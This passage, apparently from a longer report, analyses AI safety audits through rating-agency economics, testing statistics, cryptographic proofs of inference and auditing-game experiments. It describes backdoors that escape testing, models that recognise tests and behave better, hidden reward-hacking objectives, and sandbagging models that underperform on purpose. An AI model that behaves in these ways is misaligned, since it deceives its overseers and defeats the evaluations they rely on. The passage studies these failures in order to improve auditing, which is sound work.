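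Strausz finds that honesty may even require a price above the one a monopolist would choose, since a higher price reduces the largest bribe a producer will offer. In the example with free inspection, however, the best price lowers the required δ only from 0.857 to 0.854. The number of jobs matters much more. A certifier with one job a year that values next year's income at 90% of this year's meets the requirement. If a rival takes every second job, the certifier's next job is two years away and its income is worth only 81%, which is too low. Strausz therefore concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, and that price competition tends to leave a single certifier.

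The same reasoning explains why outside certifiers exist. A certifier with many clients has all their future fees to lose, but can take only one bribe at a time. When inspection is free and λ is 1, this advantage appears only with three or more producers. With just two, each producer can sustain its own reputation for honesty more easily than an outsider could. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so their auditors gain little from this effect.

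The model differs most from AI audits in what buyers learn. Strausz's buyers discover the true quality of every product they use, and he notes that imperfect detection by certifiers or consumers would require a more complicated theory. Audiences for AI safety claims often can't learn from use whether the claims were true. His assumption that false certificates come from bribes is easier to relax. In a German scandal he cites, a laboratory carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease, mainly to cut its own costs. An AI auditor can likewise issue a worthless endorsement by doing too little work, without the developer asking it to.

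### Inflated ratings and shopping for them

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled agencies that rate investments for the companies selling them. The seller sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it decides to publish it. An agency with evidence that an investment is bad therefore earns nothing by reporting it. It can earn the fee by reporting "good", but it loses its reputation if the investment later defaults. The agency tells the truth only when the fee is smaller than the expected loss from a damaged reputation.

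In the model, some investors understand the conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value. Ratings inflation is more likely when more investors are trusting, when defaults are rare (as in a boom), and when a client is large or brings repeat business. Bolton and colleagues cite an official US review in which 12 companies accounted for 80% of a sample of deals in subprime mortgage securities. An AI auditor may depend on three or four developers for all its work on frontier models.

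Even when every rating agency is honest, a seller can also mislead investors by consulting several agencies and publishing only the best rating. A developer could do the same with audits it commissions quietly. In Bolton and colleagues' model, as in earlier work by Skreta and Veldkamp that they cite, less precise ratings lead to more of this shopping. Poor access makes an audit less precise, so it makes shopping more rewarding.

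For this reason, adding a second honest agency makes the market less efficient in Bolton and colleagues' model, although Lizzeri's result on competition might suggest the opposite. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings. Whether competition helps in AI depends on who chooses the auditors. If audiences chose them, a reputation for candour would win work. At present developers usually choose, and a developer with something to hide would prefer an auditor who finds little but still has the public's respect. In the model, requiring sellers to buy both ratings would solve the problem, because sellers could no longer shop for the better rating and agencies would be paid regardless of the rating they gave.

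Rating agencies have long argued that they wouldn't inflate ratings because being caught would do too much damage to their reputation. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested this argument in a formal model. In the model, reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are its main source of income, it is too lax with some probability, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates ratings with certainty. By analogy, an auditor that only assesses frontier models gives more reason for concern than one with a large business elsewhere. Even a spotless record can't establish that such an auditor is trustworthy, because a good reputation can precede inflated ratings.

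The value of a reputation also changes over time. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro say it depends partly on fee income, default probabilities, expectations about the future and competition for analysts. In a two-period version of Bolton and colleagues' model, agencies always inflate ratings in the second period because their reputation has no future value. An AI auditor that expects to close, or whose staff hope to join the developers they audit, is in a similar position.

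Economists disagree about whether reputation keeps paid certifiers honest. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley find that it ensures sound ratings in equilibrium, though some distortion always remains because buyers of ratings need not reveal them. This result is reassuring for markets where defaults regularly show which ratings were wrong, but less so for claims that events seldom test.

### The honesty condition

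These models share a simple structure. Suppose an auditor has found that a claim is false and is deciding whether to endorse it anyway. Let G be what the auditor gains by endorsing compared with refusing, including fees, future contracts and goodwill. Let x be the chance that people later discover what the auditor did, and L the loss it then suffers. An auditor that cares only about these consequences tells the truth if

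x × L > G

An auditor is exposed only if the claim turns out to be false in a way the public notices, and the audience then concludes that the auditor knew or should have known. Bolton and colleagues skip the second step by assuming that investors can tell from a default whether the rating agency lied or made an honest mistake, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". It would often fail in AI audits, because an auditor with limited access can say "we were not shown that", and the audience usually can't tell whether that is true.

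For illustration, suppose G is 1, L is 10 and the falsehood has a 30% chance of coming to light. If it does, the audience blames an auditor that had full access 90% of the time, but blames one that had limited access only 30% of the time, because the audience more often accepts limited access as an excuse. A loss five years later also weighs less, so the table discounts it by 10% a year.

| Auditor's access | When the falsehood comes to light | Expected loss from endorsing | Honest if G = 1? |
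| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Soon | 2.7 | Yes |
| Full | After five years | 1.6 | Yes |
| Limited | Soon | 0.9 | No |
| Limited | After five years | 0.5 | No |

Limited access makes an auditor less likely to find a problem. It also makes it safer for the auditor to ignore a problem it does find, because it can later claim that it lacked the access to find it. That excuse may be true, so an audience that always rejected it would sometimes punish auditors for the developer's secrecy.

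Even so, rejecting it has some merit. Suppose audiences blamed the auditor for every false endorsement that came to light, regardless of what it had been shown, and that L were 30. An honest auditor that found nothing would then have to consider what it might have missed. With the 80% starting belief used earlier and a detection rate of 0.2, the claim still has a 17% chance of being false. The auditor's expected loss from endorsing is 0.17 × 0.3 × 30, or about 1.5, so it declines. With a detection rate of 0.9, the remaining chance is under 3% and the expected loss is about 0.2, so it endorses. Auditors would then endorse only claims they had been able to examine properly. But a small non-profit may not have 30 to lose, and some careful auditors would be penalized for bad luck.

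A milder remedy is for auditors to publish, along with the verdict, what they asked to see and what the developer refused to show them. An auditor could then use limited access as an excuse only for the material listed as refused.

The chance of exposure also depends on the type of claim. Once a model is public, thousands of people may try to get past its safeguards, so an auditor who falsely vouched for a filter could be exposed within days. A false claim about biological weapons could go undetected for years. False claims about what happens inside the company may be discovered only through an incident or an employee who speaks out. The same auditor could therefore be trustworthy about safeguards but much less so about the other two.

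### Combining detection and suppression

The honesty condition determines how often an auditor keeps quiet. Call that frequency the *suppression rate* s: the probability that an auditor endorses a claim despite having found it false. An auditor now rejects a false claim only if it finds the problem, with probability d, and then reports it, with probability 1 − s. It therefore endorses false claims with probability

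1 − d(1 − s)

If d = 0.9 and s = 0.5, an auditor checking 20 false claims finds the problem in 18, keeps quiet about 9 of those and misses the other 2, so it endorses 11 of the 20. The table uses the earlier Bayes calculation, again with a starting belief of 80% and an auditor that endorses 95% of true claims. The rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any auditor.

| Detection rate d | Suppression rate s | False claims endorsed | Belief after an endorsement |
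| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% | about 97% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 28% | about 93% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% | about 87% |
| 0.45 | 0 | 55% | about 87% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 80% | about 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 91% | about 81% |

An endorsement from the auditor with d = 0.9 and s = 0.5 is exactly as informative as one from an honest auditor with half its detection rate. If s rises to 0.9, an honest auditor with very poor access is more useful. Better access is therefore not worth having if the auditor must become much more accommodating to get it.

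An auditor can usually suppress a finding without lying. It can call the finding inconclusive, narrow the claim until it is true, or move the problem to an appendix. These methods are safer than lying because they are easier to defend later, which lowers x. They also make s hard to estimate, even for the auditor's own staff.

An adverse report from a conflicted auditor can still be fully credible. If the auditor holds back half of its adverse findings, whether they are right or wrong, it publishes half as many correct ones and half as many false alarms, so the ratio between them stays the same. A refusal from the auditor with d = 0.9 therefore still lowers belief from 80% to about 18%, as it would if the auditor were honest. Audiences should discount a conflicted auditor's praise much more heavily than its criticism.

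### What could keep an auditor honest

Many auditors of AI models are non-profits, and some take no fee from developers, which removes an obvious part of G. Staff who joined to reduce the risks from AI may also hate to endorse a false claim, even if nobody would ever find out. The models above leave out this motive, so they probably overstate how often these auditors would endorse false claims.

A non-profit auditor still has salaries to pay, and donors may judge it by how many developers work with it. Its staff may also keep quiet about a damaging finding if they believe they will do more good by keeping their influence. Working without fees also removes the profits that keep Strausz's certifier honest. Instead, the auditor risks losing its standing with donors and the public. That risk may be enough to keep it honest if donors would withdraw their money after a false endorsement, and income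 from donors fits the condition of Mathis and colleagues better than income from developers does.

Changing the terms of payment can help auditors that charge fees stay honest. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main rating agencies that issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the incentive to inflate ratings. Sellers can still hide bad ratings, so Bolton and colleagues also recommend automatic publication. They warn that an agency that has already been paid has little reason to do careful work, so somebody has to oversee its methods. A developer that pays upfront can also still hire a different auditor next time.

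Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" model in which, as the name suggests, the issuer's money would go through a platform instead of directly to the certifier. The audit's audience could also commission it. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, argue that certification plays a fundamentally different role when buyers request it than when sellers do, because sellers use it to signal. A regulator or insurer that chose and paid the auditor would have no reason to prefer a lenient one, though the auditor would still need the developer to grant access.

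Using several auditors makes it harder to keep a finding quiet if they decide independently. Suppose two auditors, each with d = 0.9 and s = 0.5, must both publish. If their errors and silences are independent, two endorsements raise belief from 80% to about 92%. If both depend on the same developer and tend to stay silent on the same occasions, belief reaches only about 88%, barely more than with one auditor. A second auditor adds most if it has different funders and doesn't expect to work for that developer again.

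Deposits change the other side of the condition by making L larger and more certain. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a scheme for "skills", packages of instructions and tools that AI agents can load. At least five auditors put up deposits and vote on each skill. An auditor that votes against the consensus loses twice the standard reward. If an approved skill later proves malicious, each auditor that approved it loses the same amount, with 40% of the forfeited money going to those who voted against the skill and 30% to whoever exposed it.

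The paper reports that honest auditing is the only equilibrium under this scheme, but it assumes that a majority of auditors, weighted by reputation, is honest. The scheme can penalize an auditor who notices something the others missed. Suppose the standard reward is 1 and four auditors approve a skill that the fifth knows is malicious. If the fifth objects, it loses 2 now and receives 3.2 if the truth comes out. If it approves, it earns up to 1 now and loses 2 if the truth comes out. Leaving aside reputation scores and protocol fees, a top-rated auditor does better by objecting only if the chance of exposure exceeds about 58%. With the 30% chance assumed earlier, approving would be better for the auditor.

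Auditors of frontier models should therefore forfeit their deposits if their endorsements prove false, not if other auditors disagree with them. But a false endorsement can take a long time to expose, so the money might have to stay locked up for years, which a small non-profit could hardly afford. An auditor would also lose nothing if the falsehood never came to light.

### Continued access as a form of payment

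All these remedies leave the auditor dependent on the developer for future access. Without access to frontier models, an auditor cannot do the work its staff joined to do or produce the research that attracts donors. Access therefore compensates the auditor even when the developer pays it nothing, as does the free computing power that METR receives.

Suppose an auditor values its access to a developer at A and thinks an adverse report would cost it that access with probability q. Even an unpaid auditor then gains q × A by endorsing. If A is 10 and q is 20%, the gain is 2, which is below the expected loss of 2.7 for an auditor with full access and early exposure. If q is 40%, the gain is 4, which exceeds that loss, so the auditor does better to keep quiet. This can happen without any threat from the developer, because the auditor acts on its own estimate of q.

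Deeper access affects both sides of this comparison. An auditor working inside the developer has more to lose if the arrangement ends, so A is higher. The auditor would also find it harder to claim later that it never saw the evidence, so x is higher too. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how easily the developer can end the arrangement. If the developer promised two years of access and gave up the right to end it early over an unwelcome report, q would be close to zero for most of that period. The pressure would return as renewal approached, unless someone other than the developer decided whether to renew.

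Such a promise covers only the developer that makes it. If an auditor publishes a damaging report on one company, other developers may be less willing to give the auditor access, and with so few developers, losing even one or two more clients could put it out of business.

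## What restricted testing can and cannot prove

Even an auditor with no reason to withhold findings can report only what its tests could find. Endorsements usually rest on a series of tests that found no problems, which is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### The statistics of finding nothing

If a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so an auditor who sees no failures in n tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that value. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, which still allows 30,000 failures in 10 million uses.

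The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 0.3% would pass all 1,000 tests only 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%, because that also depends on what one believed before the tests. The bound applies only to a single run on a fixed system. If a developer tests 20 versions that each fail 0.3% of the time, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean run to publish. If it fixes each failure and reruns the same tests, it will almost certainly get a clean run eventually.

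The same formula gives the detection rate d for an auditor who needs to see only one failure:

| True failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses | d with 100 tests | d with 1,000 tests | d with 10,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

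A few hundred tests are enough to check a claim that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. Checking a claim that a model causes serious harm less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests with no serious harm, and someone would have to judge each answer correctly.

### Two assumptions behind the bound

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way when tested as it does in real use, but either assumption could be wrong.

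Suppose that one request in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and that the model wrongly helps with 5% of those. It would then do so about 50 times in 10 million requests. An auditor who tests 1,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary use has only a 0.5% chance of seeing it happen, and would need about 600,000 tests for a 95% chance. An auditor who tests only weapons requests needs about 60 for the same chance. Good auditors don't sample at random, because choosing the right requests to test can make up for running very few tests.

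A bound from targeted testing, however, covers only the kind of request the auditor thought of. It also covers only single attempts, but people who want dangerous help will try again. If each new wording has a 0.3% chance of getting past a filter, independently of the others, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 26% chance of getting at least one through.

Tests can also overlap in what they measure. An auditor might write 50 scenarios and word each one 20 ways, giving 1,000 tests. If the model's behaviour depends on the scenario and hardly at all on the wording, the auditor has effectively run 50 independent tests, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

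The second assumption fails if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. If it recognises 90% of 1,000 tests, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the bound rises to 3%. The auditor usually doesn't know what share the model recognised, so it can't make this correction. The assumption also fails if the developer deploys a different model from the one it gave the auditor.

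### Faults that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some faults would escape any feasible amount of testing. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications it has held back. But the company has built in a *backdoor* that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly.

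The first theorem is about auditors with black-box access. If secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security assumes, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. An auditor who can query both the original and the backdoored version, but doesn't have the key, has no feasible way to find even one input on which they differ. Here "feasible" means that the computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Seeing examples of the backdoor in use doesn't help the auditor produce new examples.

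A second set of results covers white-box access, but for much simpler models. In models trained with a method called random Fourier features, the backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor who has a complete description of the network and all the training data. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is too hard to solve in practice. The evidence for this assumption comes from long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

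The rule of three remains correct for a backdoored model. Inputs that trigger the backdoor almost never occur by chance, so the failure rate in ordinary use is low. But that rate doesn't apply when someone with the key chooses the inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to plant backdoors in classifiers that are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. An ordinary saboteur might well plant a cruder backdoor that leaves traces. Their results for auditors who can inspect a model's weights also don't cover the large networks behind frontier models, so access to the weights may still help there. And the theorems concern deliberate sabotage, whereas most false safety claims are false for other reasons. The theorems do matter when a developer claims that a model contains no hidden trigger. Clean test results can't establish that, so an auditor would need evidence about who could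 have interfered with the training, which requires organisational access.

The paper also considers ways to mitigate backdoors that nobody can find. One is to train the model a little further, but backdoors covered by the first theorem can survive this. Another is to add random noise to every input, which works only if the defender knows roughly how large the triggering changes are. A trainer could also prove that it followed a standard training procedure honestly, including in its random choices. This would suit a company that only rents out computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the harder case in which the trainer also supplies the expertise, as developers of frontier models do.

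### Audits that the developer can game

A developer can mislead an auditor without cryptography if it can change its model after answering the auditor's questions. Suppose a bank with 500 male and 500 female loan applicants claims to approve both sexes at nearly the same rate. An auditor picks 100 of the men and 100 of the women at random, and the bank's model approves half of each group.

If the bank had committed to one model before the test, the only uncertainty would come from sampling, and a true gap of more than about 12 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates would be unlikely. But if the bank can switch afterwards to any model that gives the same 200 answers, it could approve all the remaining men and reject all the remaining women, making the approval rates 90% for men and 10% for women. To rule out a gap of more than 5 points, the auditor would have to check the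 model's decisions on 95% of the applicants.

Researchers call this kind of deception *fairwashing* when the audited property is fairness. The term also covers misleading explanations, for example when a company publishes a few fair-sounding rules that match most of its model's decisions, but the model makes the rest on other grounds. An audit is *manipulation-proof* if every model that fits the recorded answers would score about the same on the audited property.

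The number of questions such an audit needs depends on what kinds of model the company could be using. If the bank's model had to approve everyone above a single income level, ten well-chosen questions would locate that level among 1,000 applicants, because each answer halves the range. Large language models, however, are flexible enough to match any realistic number of recorded answers and behave differently on all other questions, so asking more questions is a poor defence. Instead, the developer has to commit to a particular model before it sees the questions, and somebody has to be able to check that it kept to that model.

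### Whether the tested model is the one in use

It is difficult to check from the outside which model a service is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines companies that sell access to a language model and might secretly substitute a cheaper one. It treats the audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts with the hypothesis that the service's answers follow the same probability distribution as the advertised model's, then looks for evidence against it.

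Cai and colleagues tried to tell four models from their quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. They trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each version, but accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, and about 80% accurate at telling larger from smaller models in one series. Crude substitutions are therefore fairly easy to catch, but subtle ones are much harder.

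Asking the model what it is hardly helps. The models could usually name their family and developer, but gave correct technical details such as their size less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to give a false name. Another method is a statistical comparison of two sets of answers. With smaller models, it detected a quantised copy less than 20% of the time and usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

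A dishonest provider can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model in only some of its replies. If it can recognise an auditor's questions, it can answer those with the advertised model and use the cheaper one for everyone else, so well-known benchmarks make poor checks. Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities give stronger guarantees than text alone. But in March 2025, OpenAI's interface supplied them for only the 20 most likely words, and Anthropic's didn't supply them.

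A quantised copy may be nearly as safe as the original, though Cai and colleagues warn that the change could affect safety. A version with different safety training would be more worrying. To detect any substitution, these tests need a trusted copy of the advertised model for comparison. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test, tried on 16 models from 10 families, that first records a "fingerprint" of each claimed model from a reference service. Such a method can expose a reseller because the developer's own service can act as the reference. If the developer is under suspicion and keeps its weights private, the auditor has no independent reference.

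### Proving a test result without revealing the model

Cryptography can replace the trusted copy. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short string computed from the model's weights. Finding different weights that produce the same string is practically impossible, so the developer can't switch models unnoticed. The developer then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a checker verify that the developer ran a computation correctly without seeing the secret numbers used in it.

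*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove that a model with fixed, private weights achieves a stated accuracy or fairness score on a public set of inputs. The method uses zkSNARKs, which are zero-knowledge proofs that are short and quick to check. Customers and other outsiders can verify the score without seeing the weights or rerunning the test.

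South and colleagues say the method works for any standard neural network, but the computing power it needs varies by model. For language models, the amount needed was a serious obstacle at the time. One system from that year took around 15 minutes to prove a single inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a set of 1,000 questions with one inference each would take more than ten days.

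Public test questions are also a weakness, because the proof is still valid if the developer has trained its model on them. Private questions would solve this, but then the developer and the auditor would each have something to hide from the other.

### Running the audit on secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that is meant to shield programs and data from whoever operates the machine. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in such an environment. The developer loads its model and the auditor loads its questions, and neither has to show the other what it loaded. The signed result shows auditors and users that a particular test program ran on a particular model.

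Cai and colleagues describe secure hardware as needing less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. In principle, it can also handle large models, because Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies use for them, supports this kind of protected computing. But everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. The paper also cites a practical attack on trusted execution environments through a computer's memory. Such attacks matter more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing because the party with a motive to cheat may own the machine and keep it on its own premises.

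### FlashProve and the cost of proof

An auditor can't confirm that the model it tested is the one that customers get. Users have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that they currently can't check which model produced a reply, and that judging from the text alone is unreliable. Zero-knowledge proofs became much faster in 2026, and in November Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply.

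The provider commits to its weights once and can then attach a proof to each reply. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), anyone who has the commitment, the question and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main figures:

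| Step | Cost for Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- |
| Committing to the weights | about 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | about 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof | about 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Extra computing | about 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model |

The previous system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae. FlashProve takes about nine seconds at its normal rate. For an audit with 1,000 full-length questions, one chip could produce the proofs in about two and a half hours and an auditor could check them all in about five hours, which even a small non-profit could afford.

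An auditor could check a random sample of replies, since proving every one would take far too much GPU time. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve produces its proofs in batches after the replies, so an auditor could collect replies as an ordinary customer and only later tell the provider which ones to prove. If the provider had used another model for 1% of replies, an auditor who checked proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies would have a 95% chance of detecting the substitution. Proving one reply in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 10% to the GPU time.

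Such a scheme isn't practical yet. Infobae reports that FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only with models that activate part of their network for each token. Its proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks its words in the same way. Commercial services usually use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, and often choose words partly at random.

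These differences have a large effect. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies the model had produced with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. A strict check would have rejected all 192, although nobody had substituted anything. Providers would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, or auditors would have to accept a looser match that leaves more room for cheating. Ticong adds that Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services and doesn't maintain the code.

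The software is another source of doubt. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning that false claims don't pass. But Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the fast program match. The fast program has produced the same results as the Lean version in every test so far. Because the code is public, outsiders can look for discrepancies themselves, which is important when a developer has written the tool that would check claims about its own models.

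Attestable, a start-up working on the same problem, claims 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model but hasn't published its code, according to Infobae. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable's system handles up to 16,000 tokens and that the company calls its measurements alpha results. *AViD Workshop 2026*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

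Proofs that give weaker guarantees can be much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the whole computation and then reveals randomly chosen parts of it. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Because the checker sees only a sample of the steps, a small deviation by the provider is more likely to go undetected than under a full proof.

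*TOPLOC* uses a compact summary of a model's activations to detect changes to the model, prompt or precision. In the paper's experiments, it caught every such change and raised no false alarms, even across different kinds of hardware. However, the checker has to run the model to compare the activations, so the method suits openly published models or auditors that already have the weights.

### A proven test can still be the wrong test

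If such a system worked, an auditor could cite the commitment in its report as the fingerprint of the model it tested. Anyone could then check whether the endorsement still covered a later version. This would help with audits going out of date when developers update their models, and it would prevent gamed audits like the bank's.

The fingerprint identifies the weights but does not show whether they are safe. A model with one of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors would still have a valid fingerprint, and every proof about its replies would be correct. The proofs also do not cover the filters and monitors around the model, or whether a company's staff respond to alarms.

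The value of a proof therefore depends on the quality of the test behind it. Suppose a fifth of false safety claims are false because customers get a different model from the one the auditor tested, and the rest because the tested model has a fault. A weak test finds 30% of the faults in whatever model it examines, and a strong one finds 80%. The auditor is honest and endorses 95% of true claims, and the starting belief that a claim is true is again 80%.

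| Test | Proof that the tested model is in use? | Detection rate | Belief after an endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | No | 0.24 | about 83% |
| Weak | Yes | 0.30 | about 84% |
| Strong | No | 0.64 | about 91% |
| Strong | Yes | 0.80 | 95% |

The proof raises confidence in a claim by about one percentage point when the test is weak and about four when the test is strong. Improving the test raises confidence much more, with or without the proof. The proof would matter more than a better test if substitution were the main reason that claims are false, as it may be for some resellers.

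A safety test has to include the kinds of request that could do harm, and testers have to try hard enough to get the model to comply and correctly judge which answers count as failures. Cryptography can't check any of this, because these judgments depend on knowledge of biology, computer security or the model's behavior. A developer that chooses the questions can therefore make the test easy and still obtain a valid cryptographic proof that its model passed.

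## Experiments on what auditors find with more or less access

Controlled experiments can show how good a safety test is. Researchers train a model to have a particular fault, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how often they find it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check the auditors' answers, which is rarely possible in audits of a real developer's claims.

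### The first auditing game

Many later experiments build on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model pursues high scores from its training process instead of what its developer wanted. Four teams then played an *auditing game*, trying to identify the objective. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). The team that failed had only API access, which let it send the model inputs and receive its outputs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho contrast this team with one that had the model's weights and training data and found the objective.

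*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that directly questioning the model in the game had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions. It adds that auditors can recover hidden objectives with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features a person can interpret.

The game is weaker evidence than it looks that deeper access helps. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a 25% chance that it would be the API-only team. The teams that got the weights also got the training data, so the result doesn't show which helped. That matters because a developer could easily give an auditor the weights without the data. The only model in the game had a hidden objective, so the game couldn't test how often auditors would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

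### The argument these experiments test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, gives several reasons why auditors need more than inputs and outputs. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss rare failures. The results also depend on which questions they ask, and a developer that knows those questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs also can't study the model separately from its filters.

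According to the paper, an auditor with white-box access can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study the mechanisms behind bad behaviour, and fine-tune the model to bring out dormant capabilities. Information about training data and methods helps auditors design better tests and trace problems to their source. The paper also concludes, more modestly, that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access and methods the auditor had.

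Most of this concerns which techniques each level of access allows. How much more auditors find with those techniques is a separate question, because an auditor can have a powerful tool and learn nothing from it.

### Models that underperform on purpose

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. A model that is *sandbagging* conceals what it can do, which could make a false claim of low capability look true. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, scored below their real ability on some tests, and the other three were honest. The auditing team had to identify which models were sandbagging. To tempt the auditors into false alarms, the first team gave two of the honest models harmless quirks, such as switching languages while reasoning.

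The auditors first had a practice game with five simpler models, and then two phases with the real ones:

| Round | Methods | Time | Sandbaggers caught | Honest models wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice game | Reading transcripts, varying prompts | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Phase one | The same, plus probes of activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
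| Phase two | Fine-tuning as well | 80 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The auditors caught one sandbagger in each of the three phases, but the number of false alarms varied widely. In phase one, they flagged every honest model and said that only Cedar, a sandbagger, should be deployed. Anyone who relied on that endorsement would have been worse off than with no audit.

One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the auditors already had as a trusted reference, padded to look bigger without changing how it behaved. They put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, partly because they expected a model of that size to do better. (The rules rewarded confident answers, so they may have exaggerated.)

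Phase one went beyond black-box testing because the auditors had the weights and used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to look for signs of deception. The probes correctly gave Cedar consistently high scores. But they also reacted to harmless quirks in other models, and the auditors didn't trust the scores enough to act on them.

Fine-tuning worked better. When the auditors trained Cedar on a single correct answer, its scores rose sharply, and their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. Fine-tuning would have exposed Oak too, but the auditors ran out of time to try it during the game and wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score on the one test where it underperformed rose by about 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning also raised an honest model's score on a difficult science test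 by 10 points, so a rise doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

An auditor checking a capability claim may not need that proof. If a little training lets a model do something dangerous, its earlier low score was a poor basis for calling it safe, whatever the reason for the score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging, because removing it is easier than detecting it. Fine-tuning access therefore probably raises the detection rate, d, more for claims about a model's capabilities than for claims about its honesty.

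### One AI auditor and 56 models

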